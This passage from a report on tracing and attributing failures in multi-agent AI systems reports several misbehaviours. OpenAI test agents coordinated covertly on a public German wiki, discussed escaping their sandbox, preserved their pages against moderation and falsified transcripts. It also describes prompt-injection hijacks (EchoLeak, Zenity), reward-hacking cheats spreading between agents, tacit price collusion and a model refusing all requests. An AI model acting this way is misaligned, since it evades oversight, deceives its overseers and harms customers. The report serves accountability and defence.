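None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's own design and one was unclear. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in its interactions, which is hard to reconcile with these findings or with Wiz's.

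An accidental experiment supports Li's method. After the security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as would be expected if the owners of those accounts were paying close attention.

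The evidence about any single account is weaker, because a faulty server can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person can write the instructions for an agent that posts exactly on schedule. Li also searched the text for signs of human direction, such as promotional language, and found no significant link with timing. Li interprets this as a sign that the two measures capture different kinds of human influence, but the text still does not corroborate the timing evidence. The results are good grounds for rejecting the claim that the famous episodes arose spontaneously, but they don't show that people wrote most of the site.

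Much of the activity was automatic. Brach and colleagues found that half of all posts that received comments got their first within about 34 seconds. But the conversations were shallow, with 93.8% of comments in Li's data replying directly to a post rather than to another comment. Brach and colleagues also tested whether the posts could harm future models. Training a model on them cut its score on a truthfulness test from 36.6% to 18.7%, but training on a similar amount of human writing from Reddit caused a comparable drop.

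### Restricting what an agent can reach

The most direct remedy is to give an agent a short list of permitted tools and sites and treat everything else as untrusted. The bicycle maker can do this immediately, without anyone else's cooperation. Its agent cannot read a malicious post on Moltbook if it cannot connect to the site, and it cannot publish an OpenAI key it does not hold.

A list of permitted destinations reduces flexibility, since a purchasing agent with three approved suppliers will never find a cheaper fourth. The list can also leave dangerous routes between those destinations open. The warranty agent and the newsletter agent both had approved access to the shared workspace, so their leak would still have happened unless the company had also restricted what they could put there. An approved tool may become dangerous after an update, and a customer's agent can arrive through a channel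 the company deliberately left open.

### Rules for shared marketplaces

A marketplace can control what happens between companies by defining terms such as "delivery", rejecting incomplete messages, requiring joint tests and suspending agents that break the rules. Payment companies have begun to build some of the infrastructure for this. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase.

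Moltbook offers some evidence that platform action can work. Li found that four coordinated accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. But Moltbook's single operator could have limited registrations and protected the database from the beginning. An operator who does not set rules or maintain basic security is of little use to participants.

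Marketplace rules do not apply once agents move elsewhere. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent open a new Telegram connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. A marketplace that monitored only its own channels would have missed those messages. Companies may also struggle to join several marketplaces if their agents' vendors follow incompatible standards.

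### The Cooperative AI Foundation–Brookings memo

The memo that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in September 2026 is meant to cover more than one company or platform. It draws on a workshop that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and that brought together 40 experts. It sets out five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs, registries of models and other infrastructure for tracing responsibility.
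- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, come into conflict or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- **Report:** find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

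These measures address gaps that the other two remedies leave. Standard IDs could reveal a ratio like Moltbook's 88 agents per owner without a security breach, and tests with other systems could reveal a leak like the one through the shared workspace. Monitoring across agents could catch failures with no obvious source. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* argues that such monitoring is especially important for diffuse and subtle incidents.

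The main open question is which actors are best placed to carry out each of these actions. The foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still lists it as a topic for discussion. Automatic containment, for example, needs someone with the authority to act on several platforms at once, and Reid and colleagues find that no operator currently has it. They also expect companies to keep many failures private to protect their reputations, so voluntary reporting would probably miss the small internal incidents from which others could learn the most. Purchasing standards can influence companies that buy agents from a vendor, but not hobbyists who download OpenClaw for free.

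A workshop in August 2026, hosted by the Center for AI Safety and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, produced partly similar proposals. According to AI Frontiers, they include agent IDs, "model deployment cards" that report how agents behave after release, and limits on what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent could not gather large sums. Limits enforced by banks would apply even to agents whose owners had set none, but would be harder to enforce on cryptocurrency that never passes through a bank. On Moltbook, cryptocurrency was the subject of one of the largest communities in the first 12 days.

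## Finding which agent caused a failure and who ran it

When the bicycle maker discovers that it has ordered 50,000 brake levers, its staff need to find the step that went wrong, the agent that took it and the organisation that ran that agent. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the cause may be an early decision whose effects appear only many steps later. Investigators therefore depend on the trace, the time-ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

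### What a trace has to record

A useful trace contains six pieces of information for every step. The table shows them for the step in which the negotiating subagent confirmed the order.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The negotiating subagent started at 9:14, run by the bicycle maker | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Time | Monday, 10:32:07, step 41 | What had already happened |
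| Input | The subagent's instructions and the supplier's message quoting boxes of ten | What information the agent had |
| Action | Sends "5,000 confirmed" | What the agent did |
| Result | The supplier's system accepts an order for 5,000 boxes | What effect the action had |
| Parent task | "Negotiate the price", which the orchestrator assigned at step 12 | Where the work came from |

Some logs keep only the agents' outputs. For the lever order, such a log would show "5,000 confirmed", which looks correct unless it is read alongside the message about boxes. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, asked experts to label the responsible component and step, and tested whether AI models could identify both. With full traces, an AI agent that could search the record named the right component in 66% of cases and the right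 step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%.

The software around the agent should write the trace, and the agent should not be able to edit it, because some of OpenAI's test agents falsified entries in their own transcripts.

### When several companies hold the logs

The bicycle maker has its subagent's trace and the supplier has the sales agent's. The traces overlap only in the messages the agents exchanged. If both companies keep those messages in full and label them with the same identifiers, an investigator can join the traces.

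If the supplier keeps only its final orders, the bicycle maker can see that the sales agent switched to boxes, but not whether an employee had changed the price list or the agent had misread it. If instead the bicycle maker discarded the messages, its staff can't tell whether the sales agent mentioned boxes at all, and they would have to rely on the supplier's account in a dispute about who should pay. Even in complete logs, a reply may appear to come before the message it answers if the companies' clocks differ by a minute.

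The company that runs the model may hold a third record, but it can struggle to link separate requests into one session, as Anthropic found. It may also delete the record before anyone asks for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. If the levers arrive six weeks after the order, this record may already be gone.

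Failures are also harder to trace when agents influence each other through shared files. If a trace records "read stock spreadsheet" but omits either the contents or the name of the agent that last changed them, it doesn't show how one agent influenced the other. Such evidence can be lost even within a single company. OpenAI erased its test agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt the shared service they had used.

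### The decisive-step test

A complete trace shows what happened, but a failed run often contains several mistakes, some of which make no difference to the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a counterfactual test to identify the ones that do. An investigator replaces one mistaken action with a correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive.

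A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if the original run τ fails (Z(τ) = 1) but the run after correcting that mistake, τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾, succeeds (Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0). If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the lever order, the sales agent switches to boxes at step 40 without pointing this out, and the subagent confirms at step 41. Correcting either step would have produced the right order, so both are decisive, and the test assigns the failure to the sales agent because it acted first. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the missed check if a later agent has the explicit job of catching the error and could still do so. Under their rule, the blame would move to the subagent if the bicycle maker had told it to verify units. Two reasonable definitions can therefore place the failure with different companies, and neither settles legal causation, which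 has its own tests.

### Two reviewers and one payment

The decisive-step test can also fail to find any cause. Suppose agents A and B each review an invoice from a fake supplier without seeing the other's decision. A wrongly approves it, B wrongly approves it a minute later, and the company pays.

If the company requires only one approval to release the payment, correcting only A's mistake does not stop it, because B's approval is still enough. Correcting only B's mistake does not stop it either. No step is decisive, so neither agent counts as the cause under the test, although both were wrong.

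If the rule requires both approvals, correcting either one stops the payment, so both steps are decisive. A gets the blame under the test only because it finished a minute earlier.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the value of an outcome among contributors, avoids both results. It starts with no wrong approvals, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the outcome's value. Here that value is 1 if the payment goes out and 0 if it does not.

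| Order of joining | Either approval suffices | Both approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 1, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 1 |
| B, then A | B adds 1, A adds 0 | B adds 0, A adds 1 |
| Average | One half each | One half each |

The Shapley value assigns the two reviewers equal shares of responsibility, which seems right, but the shares are the same whether a payment needs both approvals or only one, even though the remedies differ. If it needs both, repairing one reviewer would have prevented the payment. If it needs only one, the company has to repair both reviewers or change the rule. The Shapley value also doesn't account for how badly each agent performed, so a reviewer that ignored a fraud warning gets the same share as one that never received it.

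The calculation also requires much more computation as agents are added, because it needs the outcome for every combination of agents. Two reviewers have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. In most tests of automated attribution, the correct answer is still a single agent and a single step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend this to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes.

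### How well AI models find the failure

People find it slow and difficult to identify with certainty which agent caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. Software generated nearly all the systems, and their traces have at most ten steps. The exception is Magentic-One, a team of five agents that researchers designed by hand, whose traces run from 5 to 130 steps.

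Zhang and colleagues then gave the traces to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole trace at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On traces of more than 90 steps, its accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on Who&When. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small specialised model that represents each run as a network of steps and agents, and scores each step and agent for how likely it is to be at fault.

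| Source | What they tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o on Who&When, best method for each score | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full traces, with the option to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ASCon on runs similar to its training data | 81% | 63% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ASCon on Who&When, without further training | 46% | 20% |
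| Zheng and colleagues | Short Who&When traces, best model for each score | 67% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long Who&When traces, best model for each score | 82% | 39% |

The best scores warrant some caution. Zheng and colleagues' percentages come from only 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so 39% of the long traces is just 11. ASCon's accuracy at identifying the step that caused a failure fell by more than two thirds on unfamiliar systems, although adding its predictions to a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised that model's score on Who&When steps from 22% to 43%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models were given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, their scores fell to 61% and 28%, and a company investigating a real failure may not have the correct answer.

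Engineers can already use such tools to decide where to start looking. The tools are too unreliable to decide which company should be held responsible for one mistaken order, since even the best model picked the wrong step in most of the long traces. They are more useful for analyzing many failures together. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods were wrong about many individual cases, but they correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in Magentic-One.

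### Running the counterfactual

Most of these methods don't run the decisive-step test; instead, a model reads the trace and estimates what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Some verification mistakes, for example, are also common in successful runs. They propose restoring the system to the moment before the suspected cause, changing only that cause, and letting the agent continue.

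A restored system can behave differently from the original if its saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored copies of each and continued them with a fixed program in place of a model. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed the differences.

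An investigator who only compared the copies would have concluded that the replay was accurate. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, which does not show how often they would mislead someone studying a real agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how closely an unedited replay matches the original before drawing conclusions from an edited one.

Replay is even harder between companies. The bicycle maker could restore its own subagent and correct step 41, but it couldn't restore the supplier's sales agent. It could reuse the sales agent's recorded replies, but these stop making sense once the restored subagent writes something different. A proper test would need both companies to restore their systems and run them together.

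### Messages on a German wiki

Outsiders may have neither a trace nor a system to re-run. After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the public internet for other signs of rogue agents. They told Reuters they found some in late August 2026 on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how investigators found one of these wikis, DseWiki. They reasoned that agents with permission only to read the web might look for sites that accept changes through a GET request, which browsers normally use to fetch a page. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what software had this weakness. Its suggestions included UseModWiki, a program more than 20 years old, and DseWiki turned out to run on this kind of software.

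The agents had begun posting there on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The messages included answers to the agents' tasks and ways around the sandbox's restrictions.

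The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence. TechSpot lists four parts of it:

- The account names resembled OpenAI's. This is weak evidence because anyone can type a name.
- Traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has a great many other customers.
- The site received requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, which could have come from any ChatGPT user.
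- Visitors used internet addresses that OpenAI owns. This is the best evidence, because outsiders cannot easily use those addresses, but a visit does not prove that the visitor wrote the posts.

Together, this evidence made a good case that OpenAI ran the agents on DseWiki. OpenAI then confirmed its role, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, so there is now little doubt. The agents' purpose is less clear from outside. Ars Technica says they were probably being tested on hacking ability, but the researchers' own account, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), says their task was to retrieve information from the web. Willison also thinks it is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site.

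Confidence is much lower for the other sites found since. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a school chemistry class. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had an AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases from DseWiki. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company. By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Searching for similar phrasing is a reasonable way to find candidates, but anyone could imitate the DseWiki posts now that they are public.

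### AI models as investigators

Investigators already rely on AI to read large numbers of messages, as Wijk and colleagues did in the Hugging Face case. In September 2026, other researchers tested how well models do this on the DseWiki logs. They made a rubric of 38 findings from the human investigation, removed the original analysis from the data and gave twelve models up to two hours to write a report.

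The best models covered up to 51% of the findings. More time generally helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, which also counted the quality of its summary, rose from 29% with ten minutes to 49% with two hours. Safeguards disrupted some models' runs. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and several runs of Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average score, switched to an older model partway through.

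OpenAI's models often recognised that a group of agents might have written the posts, but they were less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from an AI company's internal deployment. To test whether they were favouring their own developer, the researchers replaced references to OpenAI with references to Anthropic and changed the internet addresses to match. OpenAI's models still tended to miss the source, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that models favoured a particular company.

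Whatever the reason, a report that omits the likely source leaves out the part of attribution that matters most to a victim. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk of such omissions. The scores are also a limited measure of skill because they come from one incident, another AI model graded the reports, and models received no credit for finding anything the human investigators had missed.

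### When models write down less of their reasoning

To establish the agents' motives in the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning. The outside investigators of DseWiki had only posts and site records, so they could see what the agents did and told each other but had to infer why.

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, more investigations will resemble the DseWiki one, even when the developer hands over everything it has. Ezell and colleagues divide agents' errors into four types: failing to observe something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly and carrying out the choice badly. If the negotiating subagent had written "the supplier now quotes in boxes, but the total is still 5,000 levers", the bicycle maker would know that the subagent had seen the change but misunderstood it. Without that sentence, the bicycle maker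 can't tell whether the subagent misunderstood the word "boxes" or overlooked it. A more prominent unit field could fix an oversight but might not prevent a misunderstanding.

Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating instead. Investigators will therefore need to rely more on inputs, actions and repeated runs. For example, if the subagent makes the same mistake in most of 50 replays, but stops making it when the supplier's message has "BOXES" in capital letters, an oversight becomes the more likely explanation. Such experiments need the exact model version and surrounding software, so developers have to keep both available for longer.

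### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause of an agent's failure: the system's design and training, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in what it did. They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public notices described the flaw but not the assistant's reasoning or the design of its filters. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. They also had no good way to judge whether the repair was adequate.

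Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in a report from what it should keep for investigators, so that such questions can be answered without publishing everything.

| Information | In the report | Available to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and surrounding software, with times and session identifiers |
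| System | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documents | Training and design documents, records of changes, access for reconstructing the incident |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

When an incident involves both companies, the bicycle maker's report should also identify the supplier's agent, include the shared message identifiers and state which records the bicycle maker has asked the supplier to preserve. Otherwise an investigator may learn of the supplier's logs only after the supplier has deleted them.

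Existing incident databases contain far less, because they rely mainly on news articles and voluntary submissions. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, dates the DseWiki case to spring 2024. A separate OECD entry for the same case, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives May 2023. Both dates are wrong by years, and anyone counting entries would count the incident twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is more careful, describing the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI" and referring readers to the researchers' evidence.

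A good template also achieves nothing if a company decides that an event does not need a report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but classed the DseWiki case as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it did not intend, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the DseWiki case for weeks before the researchers published. The Next Web notes that the case does not fit neatly into the EU code's reporting categories, which cover security breaches and serious harm. In a statement quoted by CTech, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It promised a disclosure framework within weeks. A rule based on what the agents did, such as writing to an outside system without permission,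 would have covered DseWiki whichever category OpenAI chose.

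## Harm that no single agent caused

Even a complete trace helps only if it contains a fault, which it often does. The sales agent's switch from single levers to boxes may be one message among thousands, but an investigator who finds it knows what to correct. Sometimes several faults do harm only in combination, as when a payment needs two approvals and both reviewers approve a fake invoice. The trace still shows each mistake, although people may disagree about how to divide the blame.

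Harm can also arise when every agent has behaved acceptably. Suppose four makers of brake levers each let an agent set prices, with the instruction to maximise long-run profit. Each agent's records show that rivals soon match a price cut, so each holds its price at €9, although ordinary competition would bring it down to €7. A bicycle maker buying 5,000 levers therefore pays €10,000 too much. No agent sent another a message or broke an instruction, so the decisive-step test has no mistaken action to correct. Reid and colleagues point out that failures arising from interaction can be beyond any one organisation's controls, and here each maker controls only one of the four prices.

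### Pricing agents that keep prices high

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether agents price this way when they run on different companies' models. Four simulated sellers set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. Each seller's agent ran on the cheapest model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee prompted the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning rivals' strategies or coordination. The agents could not communicate, but each saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each.

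In this market, sellers who each respond only to the current round would charge 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four would charge 2.05. High prices are hard to sustain because a seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's to 0.08. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit had risen from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

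| Models behind the four sellers | Average price | Collusion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers scored below zero because their prices drifted so high that buyers left the market. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, yet the sellers did not profit.

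In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, it would be hard to decide which seller to blame for high prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest usual starting price, and prices settled well above the level that DeepSeek sellers reached among themselves. But the DeepSeek sellers eventually charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and took more of the profit. A regulator would therefore find that the sellers that led prices up gained less than those that followed. Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, which none of these sellers made.

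Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied why agents avoid cutting prices. They ran two-seller markets with GPT-4, then reset them to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had under its original plan. Only the agent's notes had changed, so concern about price wars was at least part of why it avoided cutting prices. The agents also charged more under a prompt that stressed profit than under one that mentioned selling more by undercutting, though both prompts led to prices above the competitive level.

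Whether agents keep prices high can depend on their instructions, their number and how they are set up. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about the short term, and was 3% with five patient agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and made only occasional updates moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who read only the prompt and tested only the model could miss the difference between these two setups.

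All of these markets are simulations, and Lee used one prompt and small models, so the ranking of models will probably not last. For evidence from real markets, Lee cites a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not when only one did.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike Lee's sellers, who followed their instructions, the agents that did harm in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) broke an explicit rule, but most of them would not have broken it alone. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

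Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats.

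| What agents saw | Share that cheated | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates / an accepted cheat | 4% / 94% | Teammates' earlier behaviour |
| No cheating neighbour / at least one | 2% / 44% | Mostly neighbours' earlier behaviour |
| No accepted cheat in a prepared record / one | 44% / 96% | The experimenter |
| An acceptance later reversed by an audit / one left standing | 68% / 96% | The experimenter |

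The difference between 4% and 94% comes from live teams, so it does not by itself prove that seeing a cheat caused the cheating. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems, which would affect both the teammate who cheated first and the one who cheated later. The prepared records are better evidence of cause because Vaid inserted a real agent's cheat and changed one feature at a time. The rise from 44% to 96% can therefore be attributed to the cheat in the record. The starting figure of 44% is high, probably because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, that one sentence led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

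The comparison of neighbours comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six others. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. But Vaid did not decide which of the remaining agents cheated, so agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the others in other ways. For example, in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

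Rejecting a cheat did not reliably deter other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The record still showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents were more effective when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

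More than 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the two companies' models do not reliably differ in this way.

The experiments don't show how often cheating would spread in a real company. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent had to fail, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Real tasks are usually possible, and a company may delete bad work instead of displaying it. Many of OpenAI's test agents discussed possibly unsolvable exercises on a shared message board before joining the attack on Hugging Face. Their behavior fits the pattern in the experiments, but nobody ran a comparison group without the board.

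Each cheating agent broke the rule, so an investigator could blame each one. But replacing them with fresh copies of the same model would achieve little while the accepted cheat stayed in the record. Correcting the automatic check would be more useful. People designed that check, and it accepted work that the instructions forbade.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers described both parts of this difficulty long before language models. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision when many officials contributed to it in different ways. Thompson argued that two familiar responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to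 ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

Thompson wrote about human officials, while Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair only if they can predict its behaviour, and that with a learning machine they in principle cannot. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can be held responsible in the traditional sense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) connects the two problems, arguing that AI agents also create a problem of many hands when they interact to produce a collective action.

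One reply is that people remain responsible for creating and running the system. Somebody gave the bicycle maker's newsletter and warranty agents a shared workspace, and knew or should have known that agents use what they find. The company could not have predicted that the newsletter agent would send dealers a file of customers' injuries, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the exact accident. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible when people act jointly.

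The reply works less well for the four lever makers. No maker's agent could have kept prices high alone, but each maker chose to let an agent set prices, and each could have noticed its margins rising and asked why. Each is therefore responsible for its own part, though perhaps not for the whole overcharge.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, aims to prove that above a certain level of autonomy no fair division of responsibility exists. Its model represents people and AI agents, with arrows showing whose output affects whom. The theorem applies only where the arrows form a loop containing at least one person and one AI agent. In one such loop, the purchasing manager sets limits for the orchestrator, the orchestrator instructs the negotiating subagent, and the subagent's reports lead the manager to change the limits.

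The theorem uses two measures of an agent's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that cannot be inferred from its supervisor's beliefs. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop.

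Responsibility for each type of outcome is divided into shares, which have to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some minimum.
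- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect. By attributability, everyone outside the loop gets nothing. A lemma then states that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every prediction depends on an AI agent whose choices are partly hidden. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

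Λ > 1 − 1/n.

This threshold is the "Accountability Horizon". For the manager, the orchestrator and the subagent, n is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.9 and nobody bears the remaining 0.1. According to the paper, audits and better records cannot remove this remainder unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The paper reports tests of the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but these check only that the model is consistent with itself.

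### Which premise carries the conclusion

The paper acknowledges that non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. The contradiction comes mostly from the foreseeability and completeness conditions, which can conflict even without any AI. Suppose a driver takes a bend so fast that there is a 20% chance of a crash, and crashes. Foreseeability limits the driver's share of responsibility to 20%, but completeness requires it to be 100%, since nobody else is involved. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, because we normally use foreseeability to decide whether someone should have recognised a risk, not to limit their share of the blame to the size of that risk.

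The paper assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1 whenever autonomy is below the threshold. Without that assumption, fair divisions can be impossible below the threshold too, so the sharp boundary comes partly from how the model is set up.

The lemma is also doubtful, because a member who knows little about the agents' choices need not find the outcome improbable. In Lee's experiment, 19 of the 20 markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers ended near monopoly profit. Someone who knew this could confidently predict high profits in the next such market without knowing any agent's reasoning or being able to predict its next price.

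The theorem fits pricing agents poorly. Lee's simulated markets contain no people, so they lack the loop the theorem requires. In a real market, buyers would complete the loop because the agents respond to purchases. Under the theorem, the overcharged customers would then be among those who might share responsibility.

### Collective and strict responsibility

The theorem concerns shares of responsibility held by individuals, so one way to avoid it is to hold a group responsible as a whole. The paper accepts that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group caused the outcome. Strictly, the foreseeability limit on each member would also have to be removed, or the shares would still fall short. The paper finds that the impossibility would return at a higher level of autonomy if the limit applied to what the group could foresee by pooling its knowledge.

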